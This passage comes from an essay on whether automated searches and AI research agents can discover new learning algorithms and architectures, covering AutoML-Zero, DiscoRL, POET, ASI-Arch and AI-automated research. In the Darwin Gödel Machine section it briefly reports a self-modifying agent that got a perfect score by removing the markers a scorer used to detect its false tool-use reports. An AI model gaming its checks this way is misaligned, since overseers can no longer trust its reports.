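The estimate would also have to measure the right thing. Without a good test for valuable new concepts, a search has no score to maximise. Puzzles might be a partial substitute. The Tiny Recursive Model's results suggest that testing networks on ARC-AGI-1 takes little enough compute for a search to use it easily, but also that the test is a poor measure of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what people want to measure, but even the leading models scored almost nothing on it at first, so the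 small networks in a search would probably all have scored zero.

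## Automated search for learning algorithms and open-ended evolution

Architecture searches keep gradient descent fixed, so they can't discover a better learning algorithm. Finding one requires an outer loop that varies the learning algorithm and scores each candidate by how well a new system performs after learning with it.

### Evolving an algorithm from simple arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Each candidate is a short program with three parts. Setup fills a small memory with starting values, Predict reads an example and writes an answer, and Learn reads the correct answer and changes the memory. The programs can use 65 operations typically learned by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number or taking a sine. The researchers excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

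The search starts with a population of empty programs. It uses the same evolutionary method as Google's earlier search for image-classifier cells, copying and mutating the better candidates and removing the oldest. A mutation can insert or delete an instruction, rewrite one of the three parts at random, or change what an instruction reads or writes. The test problems were so small that one processor core could try 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The largest experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days, and at that speed they could try 9 to 43 trillion programs.

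They needed that many because good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even on simple linear problems, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method. Random search had nearly matched more sophisticated methods at choosing cells for image classifiers, but here it found nothing on nonlinear problems.

In one experiment, a small hidden network with random weights generated the correct answers. When the search used a single hidden network, evolution simply copied that network's weights into the program. When it used up to 100 hidden networks with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and a program evolved that could learn them. It predicted $\hat y = v \cdot \max(0, Mx)$ for an input $x$, then updated its two sets of weights by

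$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,(v \odot h)\,x^{\top}, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,h$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\eta$ is the step size, $h$ is 1 for every hidden unit that was active and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. The rule for $M$ is exactly the one given by backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients layer by layer. The rule for $v$ is approximate because it uses whether each unit was active, where the exact rule would use how active it was.

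For this experiment the researchers had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match the known solution. They then lifted these restrictions and evolved programs to tell apart pairs of categories in small photographs. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. It used several techniques that people already used, such as rescaling each gradient to a standard length and combining the weights from many training steps. Evolution also adapted the programs to the amount of training data. With only 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs began adding noise inside the network, which discourages memorising, compared with none of 30 runs with 800 examples.

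People still supplied the division into predicting and learning, the loop that presents one example at a time, the correct answers and the score. The programming language had no loops or function calls, so evolution would have had to invent every layer of a deep network separately. The experiments show that search can find a learning algorithm with few hints, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find one people haven't already thought of.

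### DiscoRL

Other researchers searched for better reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and Miao, 2021) describes the long-term goal as a single general-purpose algorithm that works on many kinds of task. The research paper of the same title reports that a search on simple tasks rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts each prediction of future reward towards a later, better-informed one.

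A critic of Byrnes's essay on evolution cited this as a case of search inventing a learning algorithm. Byrnes replied that the researchers had made sure their search space contained temporal-difference learning. He calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits to a program that included probably thousands of lines of human-written code. He thinks outer-loop search is too slow to do most of the design work.

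DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a harder case for him. An ordinary agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and usually a value function, which predicts future reward. A DiscoRL agent makes additional predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change by

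$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta)$$

where $L_\eta$ measures the distance between the agent's outputs and the targets, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\eta$ stands for the meta-network's weights. These start out random, so the first targets are useless. The outer loop estimates the reward $J(\theta')$ that the updated agent earns and changes the meta-network to increase it:

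$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

with its own step size $\beta$. AutoML-Zero gets one score from each trial, but this method gets a direction of improvement for every weight in the learning rule. That weakens Byrnes's objection about slowness.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of agents learning in parallel, each in its own environment, while sharing one meta-network. The researchers discovered a learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games. For a second rule, Disco103, they added 30 three-dimensional tasks and the 16 games of ProcGen, which generates new levels at random. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) notes that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play.

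The researchers test a rule by freezing it and using it to train new agents from scratch. On Atari, agents trained with Disco57 had an average score of 13.86 over the middle half of results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1. This beat every human-designed rule in the comparison, including DeepMind's own MuZero. Disco57 was discovered on these same Atari games, so ProcGen, which was not used in its discovery, is a fairer test. Disco57 beat the published methods there too. Both rules also worked on three further games that were not used to discover either of them, and Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with the number and variety of environments used for discovery.

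The extra predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how undecided the agent's policy would soon be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had reported similar work from the same group on a smaller scale. Learning a rule entirely on toy problems produced an alternative to value functions, and the rule had some success on Atari.

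In DiscoRL, people chose the environments, the rewards, the agents' network design, the use of gradient descent and the idea that a rule should produce targets. They also kept a conventional estimate of each action's value, and the outer loop used a conventional reinforcement-learning method to estimate how the agents' rewards would change. The search therefore replaced the part of the system that determines what an agent should learn from an experience. That part is important, and the search produced a neural network that nobody wrote or fully understands, which Byrnes doubted outer-loop search could do. However, each agent still has to learn every game from scratch.

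### An independent test with random games

Few people outside the groups that made such rules have compared them. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes "a severe lack of comparison" between the methods for discovering them.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, used DiscoRL's procedure to discover a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games built from random neural networks. In each game, one network determines how the state changes after an action, and two others determine the reward. He kept only games in which an ordinary learning agent could beat simple fixed patterns of action. The discovery run used about 1/150 as much experience as Disco57's. The table gives average scores on six games made by people, after 4 million steps of training. DQN is a human-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015.

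| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six human-made games, so training on random games did help. It still did worse than DQN on all of them. Gaspard suggests that his random games may have been too similar, or the training too short. These games last only 128 steps and give a reward at every step, so they offer little practice at working towards a distant goal.

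DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game's memory, whereas DiscoRL's agents learned from images over as many as 200 million steps. The comparison suggests that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it was discovered, but it doesn't refute the original results.

### Clune's three pillars

Jeff Clune wants to automate the whole process. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two routes to general intelligence. On the "manual path", researchers invent the building blocks one at a time, then work out how to combine them. Clune lists dozens of candidates, including attention, planning, curiosity and ways to prevent forgetting, and asks how many more have yet to be invented. He thinks combining them is as daunting as inventing them, because a part that works well with some components can fail with others.

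The other route is to build an AI-generating algorithm that learns as much of this as possible. Clune says it needs three pillars: learned architectures, learned learning algorithms, and automatically generated environments for agents to learn in. He expects this route to succeed first but is very unsure. His main reasons are that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as in computer vision, and that evolution has already produced general intelligence this way.

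Clune therefore agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a lot is missing, but disagrees about whether people have to find it. Many items on Clune's list are small, such as good learning rates, so a long list doesn't by itself imply a long wait. Evolution supports automated search less than it seems to, because a rerun small enough to compute may leave out whatever made evolution work. Clune's two routes also don't describe language models well. "Communication / language" is on his list, and models acquired it by training on human text, with an architecture that people designed.

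He thought generating environments would be the hardest pillar and noted that hardly anyone had worked on it. Seven years later, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, still describes research on it as very sparse.

### Why a fixed goal can hide the way to it

A search for general intelligence has no good score to maximise. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that a score can be harmful even when you have one, because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. For example, vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but their developers weren't trying to build computers, and anyone who judged inventions only by how well they calculated would have rejected them.

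They tested this with simulated robots in a maze where the way out first leads away from the exit. One search rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere new. It scored a final position $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ nearest positions that other robots had reached:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

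In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in only 3. Rewarding closeness had trapped robots in dead ends near the exit. But when the maze's outer wall was open, novelty search did hardly better than the other method, because robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering into empty space. Rewarding novelty helps when most new things are also useful steps, and almost none of the possible designs for a mind would be useful steps.

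In 2019, Clune, Stanley, Lehman and Rui Wang introduced POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which generates new challenges while training agents to solve them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and the challenges are obstacle courses. POET periodically mutates the courses, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, favouring unusual ones. Each walker practises on its own course, but POET regularly tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

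In POET, one walker learned to cross flat ground on its knee and got stuck with that gait. A copy that moved to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when it returned to the flat course it was faster than the original. POET also produced walkers that could cross courses so hard that training directly on them failed. The sequence of courses would have been hard to plan in advance.

Digital organisms provide more evidence that intermediate steps matter. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported an experiment with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete. A complex logical operation called EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU earned a reward. However, the researchers had chosen the intermediate rewards themselves.

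### A definition that can be tested

People often call a process open-ended if it keeps producing interesting new things, which makes it hard to say when one has failed. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter definition in 2024. An observer watches a system's outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's expected error on output number $T$ after studying the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

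- Its outputs are novel, so for every $t$ and $T > t$, some later output $T'$ has $\ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$.
- They are learnable, so for every $t < t' < T$, studying more of them helps, and $\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T)$.

Television static is not open-ended because its thousandth frame is no harder to predict than its tenth, and studying earlier frames doesn't help predict later ones. A program that counts upwards is learnable but soon stops being novel.

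Researchers can apply this definition to any system that saves its outputs by training the same predictor on longer and longer portions of the record. A finite run can show that novelty has stopped, but not that it will continue forever. The result also depends on the observer, since a forgetful observer might find the same outputs new again. The definition doesn't require the outputs to be useful, so a system could meet it by producing ever stranger obstacle courses without getting closer to general intelligence.

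### Self-play

Self-play seems to offer an endless supply of challenges, because the opponent improves whenever the learner does. In AlphaZero, a network looks at a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a prediction $v$ of the result. A tree search uses these to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities $\pi$. After the game ends with result $z$, training lowers

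$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

so the network learns to predict results and to choose at once the moves that previously took a search to find. This makes the next search stronger.

The network learned more than skill at calculation. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere found that during training it came to encode information about many human chess concepts, such as king safety. A later team extracted concepts that seemed new to people, and four grandmasters solved more puzzles involving those concepts after studying examples. Benson-Tilsen's doubts about how much structure AlphaZero acquired look too strong for chess. He is right that the structure is narrow, since training on chess rewards only concepts that are useful in chess.

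Self-play doesn't teach a program to handle every position, even in the game it trains on. KataGo, a Go program trained much as AlphaZero was, plays far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it, and a refined version won more than 97% of its games, mostly by capturing large circular groups of KataGo's stones. Amateurs could beat this opponent. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to handle such positions, because its usual opponent had the same weakness.

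A richer game produces more variety. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, teams of agents went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The researchers rewarded none of these behaviours directly. But the agents had only a few kinds of object to use, and they eventually stopped finding new strategies.

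These results fit Benson-Tilsen's objection that evolution's version of self-play is much richer than AlphaZero's, so we can't infer the power of one from the power of the other.

| | AlphaZero | Natural evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Versions of the same network | Other species as well as the organism's own |
| Possible moves | Fixed by the rules | Change as bodies and senses evolve |
| Success | Win, draw or loss | Surviving offspring, in surroundings that other organisms keep changing |
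| Cooperation | None | From parental care to cells that live inside other cells |
| Learning mechanism | Fixed by people | Evolves too |

The objection doesn't establish which of these differences matter. Cooperation, for example, brings its own problems, because a team's score can rise while its members get worse at working with anyone else. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained pairs of agents to make soup together in a cramped simulated kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm, scored 18.5 with their usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, which was 9.8 points worse than before any training. They had learned habits that suited one partner but got in the way of others. Agents trained with Disco103 did better with unfamiliar partners, scoring 10.0, but that was still slightly worse than untrained agents.

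### Why artificial evolution tends to stall

Biologists and computer scientists have tried since at least the early 1990s to make evolution inside a computer continue indefinitely. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, programs competed for memory and processor time. Some soon evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying instructions. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. But later changes were mostly variations on what had already evolved.

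In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues tested for open-ended evolution statistically, by measuring how quickly new components arose and whether they lasted. They found that this activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they compared it with. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his system, Geb, passed the test. Its creatures were still very simple compared with animals, so either the test was too easy or unbounded novelty isn't enough to produce complex organisms.

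One reply is that these systems had far too little computing power. Natural evolution used vastly more, and most of its lineages have stayed microbes. But more computation won't help much if a system has already exhausted what its world allows. A better-supported reply is that the worlds were too simple. The original POET had only a few types of obstacle, and it began to run out of new courses that walkers could solve. An improved version in 2020 used a much more flexible encoding for its courses and was still producing new solvable ones when the run ended.

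That result suggests that stalling comes partly from the search space, which people can fix. But the enhanced POET still produced only landscapes for a walker to cross. To progress towards general intelligence, a system would need environments that reward prediction, communication and invention, and people don't know how to specify such a range of environments without choosing in advance most of what the agents will learn.

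### What would count as success

The case that search can supply the missing ideas would be much stronger if a discovered algorithm produced agents that form reusable concepts in environments unlike any used to discover it. Rediscovering backpropagation and beating MuZero at video games don't settle the question.

For example, researchers could discover a learning rule using games about moving objects, freeze it, and use it to train a new agent in a simulated chemistry laboratory with unfamiliar laws. The agent would learn from one set of reactions, then face different problems that depend on the same hidden quantity. If it had formed a concept of that quantity, it should need far fewer experiments to solve the new problems than an agent starting from scratch. Researchers could also alter the agent's internal representation of the quantity, as Gurnee and colleagues did with countries in Claude,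 and check whether its answers to several kinds of question change together.

The comparison would have to include the best human-designed algorithm, given the same network, experience and computing power. Otherwise, the network or the environments might explain the result. The test environments would also have to stay hidden during discovery. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates algorithm-discovery problems automatically, already separates the tasks used for development from hidden ones used for testing. In one of its problems, the development tasks are the Atari games Breakout and Freeway. Hidden tasks would be more informative if they differed from the development tasks more than Atari games differ from one another.

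DiscoRL's rule worked on unfamiliar games, which is the easier half of this test, but its agents carry over nothing they learn from one game to the next. A natural next experiment would train each agent on a series of different environments during discovery and reward the meta-network for how quickly the agent learns the later ones. If agents trained with the resulting rule needed less and less experience in new kinds of environment, that would be evidence that search had found something people had not designed. If they improved only in environments similar to the old ones, Benson-Tilsen could reasonably say that the important ideas were still missing.

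## AI systems as researchers searching for new designs

AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL began their searches without any information about earlier AI research. Language models have been trained on much of that research, and they can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Some people therefore think it will matter little if important ideas are missing, because AI systems will help find them.

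Demski made a modest version of this argument in his exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He doesn't think AI systems have to be very creative to speed up research. Companies are concentrating on programming and agents partly because those skills let AI systems take over more of their own researchers' work. He expects this to give engineers more time to think creatively and to help them see sooner which abilities the systems still lack. Changes as big as training on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers would then come faster and faster.

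In March 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and adds in brackets that Altman would look for the architecture with AI's help. Marcus considers the remark a retreat, because fourteen months earlier Altman had claimed to know how to build AGI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that the new architecture would be a big gain, not that AGI depends on it.

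### How ASI-Arch searches

ASI-Arch is one of the more ambitious attempts to have language models design architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to DeltaNet in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. DeltaNet is a human-designed form of linear attention that, when it stores a new value for a key, corrects what its memory already holds for that key.

Each round starts from one of the ten best designs so far, with four others for comparison. The program also retrieves three notes from a library of about 150, which the researchers prepared from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. A language model then proposes a change, explains it and writes the code. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat earlier ones or contain obvious errors, such as giving a network access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. If the code crashes during training, another language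 model reads the error message and tries to fix the code. After training, a third model compares the results with those of related designs and writes an analysis for later rounds.

The first test uses a tiny network of 20 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. The program then gives the design a score:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

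The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in accuracy on standard tests. The function $\sigma$ flattens large differences so that neither term can dominate. $J$ is a language model's grade, from 0 to 1, for qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty.

ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs in about 10,000 GPU-hours, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. The researchers retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and judged 105 to be state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table compares the best and worst of these five with three human designs. On HellaSwag, a model must pick the sensible ending to a short passage. Lower perplexity is better.

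| Design | Average accuracy on 14 tests | HellaSwag | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 56.29% | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46% | 57.55% | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 58.58% | 16.66 |
| ASI-Arch, best of five | 52.01% | 58.47% | 15.77 |
| ASI-Arch, worst of five | 51.11% | 57.17% | 16.26 |

The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. The average gain of all five was 0.56.

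### How much ASI-Arch found

Accuracy gains this small could easily be noise. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained networks of the same size on 100 billion tokens, nearly seven times as many, with eight different random seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the training data came in the same order. Xu and colleagues' own table also gives reason for caution, because Gated DeltaNet's average accuracy was 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet's, even though they told the language-model judge to treat Gated DeltaNet as a 10 and DeltaNet as a 5.

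*Physics of Language Models* found that HellaSwag scores and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable across seeds. None of ASI-Arch's five designs beat Mamba2 on HellaSwag, but all five had lower perplexity, one of them by only 0.01. The improvement in perplexity is therefore probably real, but *Physics of Language Models* also warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

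The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the slowest design took, DeltaNet could have trained on almost 50% more text, which might have closed part of the gap.

More than three-quarters of the designs beat DeltaNet in the first test, which suggests that DeltaNet was easy to improve on at that scale. Similarly, almost any design from the search space did well in the cell-based searches.

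The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and its claims drew scorn. *ASI-ARCH: "Does this hold up?"*, a short online critique, accepts that the engineering is useful but calls the system "a very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator". It objects that a language-model judge may reward a persuasive explanation instead of a good design. The worry is reasonable because the judge's grade has more influence late in the search, when $\sigma$ has flattened the other two terms. Xu and colleagues report that this grade rose throughout, which could mean that the designs got better or that the proposals increasingly suited the judge.

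The critique also rejects the paper's original claim to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery. That claim rested on a nearly straight-line graph of successful designs against computation. But if one design in 17 passes a fixed standard, the number of successes will grow steadily as more designs are tested, even if earlier designs don't help improve later ones.

Two other results are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues had the system turn the patterns in its best designs into general rules and apply them to three other kinds of network. All three improved, by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points, though the researchers report only the variant they selected for each. A library of notes prepared by an AI system also worked about as well as the original, so people may not need to prepare the library themselves.

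ASI-Arch can write any code for the layer, so its search space is far larger than a choice among seven operations, but it stayed close to published work. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify where each component came from, and it traced 52% to the human literature, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original ideas. In the 105 best designs, only 7% of components were classified as original. The best designs mostly combine gates and convolutions, which people had used for decades. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a later system, but its table gives the same scores for the same five designs, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

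A search like this can also discard good ideas, because it relies on small training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a sequel to the study of random seeds, tested Canon layers, which add small direct connections between neighbouring tokens. Their benefit was mostly invisible in ordinary networks with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but it was consistent in transformers of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. ASI-Arch's largest test used 15 billion tokens. The researchers who proposed Canon layers found them using synthetic tasks, where differences between architectures show up much sooner. An automated search could use such tasks too, but someone would first have to decide which skills to test.

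### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can search for algorithms as well as architectures. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a user's program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose edits to the parts the user has marked, and an evolutionary search keeps promising versions to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up some of the code used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

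The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues the same month, is a program that uses a language model to write software and can rewrite its own tools and working methods. The researchers reasoned that a better programmer should also be better at improving its own code. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems it solved rose from 20% to 50%. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including weak ones, because these can lead to strong ones later. When the researchers made it build only on its latest version, it did worse, as Clune's earlier work on open-ended search would suggest.

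| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | Code for one type of layer | Training method and data | Loss, standard tests and a language model's grade |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a user's program | The rest of the program | A scoring program from the user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The language model's weights | Share of programming problems solved |

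AlphaEvolve has the widest range, since a user could in principle give it a learning algorithm to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to improving itself, but it can't change the neural network it relies on for most of its reasoning. All three need a score that a computer can calculate quickly, and a search may exploit any flaw in that score. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had run its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

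### What AI researchers could do in 2026

In October 2026, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents could change a small language model's architecture, its training and the code that runs it. They worked on nine separate goals, such as using fewer parameters or less training data, while keeping the model's predictions above a set standard. In each search, they could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes on one GPU.

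The agents did well within these limits. In the best search for a smaller model, they cut the number of parameters from 50 million to 13 million. A conventional program that could only adjust a list of predefined settings got it down to 26 million, so being able to rewrite the code helped. Across all nine goals, the agents made 32 distinct findings. In one, the network runs the same layers repeatedly with a different learned adjustment each time, which closely resembles work that people published the same year. A new search then combined the best findings and trained a model for an hour. Its prediction error was 2% lower than that of the reference model, which was about the same size.

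Chen and colleagues also compared ways of organising the search. One simple procedure made a single change at a time and kept each change that helped. This procedure ranked second with both models, ahead of several elaborate systems that used teams of agents or trees of hypotheses. Nobody has yet found a way of organising AI researchers that clearly works best.

All nine goals concern efficiency, and the agents always had a number to improve, but most of the important research questions have no such number. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each paper. The papers'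 original authors graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The authors rejected both results. Repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

The test used only two papers, and the graders already had their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to different ones. Stronger models have also appeared since. But the test separates carrying out research from deciding what would answer a question, and finding missing ideas seems to depend more on deciding what would answer a question.

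The companies' own measures look more impressive. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. "Leads" here covers work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

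OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The news site Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

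None of these measures counts new ideas. Claude could write every line of Anthropic's code while people still chose every research direction. The figures support Demski's claim that AI systems are taking over routine work and are compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found.

### How much faster new ideas would arrive

Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI systems can speed up the research that leads to AGI, but he thinks they probably won't make it more than about twice as fast. He argues that people can't produce fundamental ideas ten times as quickly just because they have ten times as much spare time. He thinks such ideas probably depend on deep context and a long struggle with the problem, judging from the history of ideas. He also doubts that OpenAI and similar companies are working on the right ideas. If they aren't, tripling their speed would achieve little.

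A simple calculation shows what his view requires. Suppose that a share $p$ of the time it takes to reach a new idea goes on work that AI makes $s$ times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%. The total is 28%, so ideas arrive about 3.6 times as fast.

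The table applies this to the earlier waiting-time formula, in which ideas come one after another at an average of one per decade. It assumes that AI makes its share of the work ten times faster from now on.

| Share that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if that share took no time at all | Chance of two missing ideas within ten years | Chance of five missing ideas within ten years |
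|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 34% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 54% | 4% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 87% | 29% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 97% | 60% |

Benson-Tilsen expects the speed-up to stay below two, which requires the share to be less than about 56%. Nobody has measured this share for ideas as big as gradient descent. Improving AI further at the same tasks also helps less and less. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a computer program that spends half its time on one step. Making that step 50 times faster nearly doubles the program's speed, but making it another ten times faster adds almost nothing.

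The calculation may be unfair to Demski because it covers only one project. If engineers now spend a fifth of their time thinking about new approaches, automating the rest of their work would let them spend five times as long thinking. New ideas might then come up to five times as often, even if each one took just as much thought. This works only if an extra hour of thought is as productive as the first. Benson-Tilsen would probably disagree that it is, because he thinks ideas come to the few people who have struggled with a problem for years. The routine work might even be part of that struggle, because someone who builds a system by hand may notice something odd about it.

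Faster programming also doesn't shorten the experiments themselves. Each design in ASI-Arch's first stage needed between five and six GPU-hours on average, and a language model that proposed designs ten times faster wouldn't have reduced that. Companies can buy more GPUs to run more tests at once, but some tests have to wait for the results of others.

### Whether a new paradigm would mean a long delay

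*New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions whether a missing idea would delay AGI much. Scott Alexander responds to people who conclude that AGI must be far off because language models can't become AGI. He compares AI methods to a family tree and asks how much of today's technology a new paradigm would have to replace. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong at the transformer, which is a recent branch of the tree.

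Lindy's law already implied a 25% chance of another discovery that big within three years, and he thinks the wait will be shorter than the law suggests. Growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for easy discoveries running out, and AI systems will soon contribute as well.

If scaling stops working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it left off, so a forecast that extended the current trend might be right even if language models never become AGI.

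This is a good reply to anyone who treats "we need a new paradigm" as a reason to stop worrying. It is weaker against Benson-Tilsen, because the result depends on which earlier discovery we count from. Alexander's list dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, to 1967. The same rule gives a 25% chance of another discovery that size only after about 20 years. Benson-Tilsen's first example of a significant idea is gradient descent, which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described in 1847. Counting from that gives about 60 years. Nobody should take these numbers very seriously, but they show that we can't use the rule to determine how big the missing idea is.

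Existing proposals may also need years of work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet it took people many years of research to work this out. Companies already have enough computing power to scale up a working design quickly, but that doesn't help them recognise the right one. The history of Canon layers suggests that a good design can look ordinary until someone tests it at considerable expense.

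Another commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* argued that language models would presumably have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better paradigm. That requirement may be too strict, since in Demski's argument they only have to assist. But if scaling stalls before they surpass human researchers, people will still have to come up with the new paradigm, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could help them mainly with the engineering.
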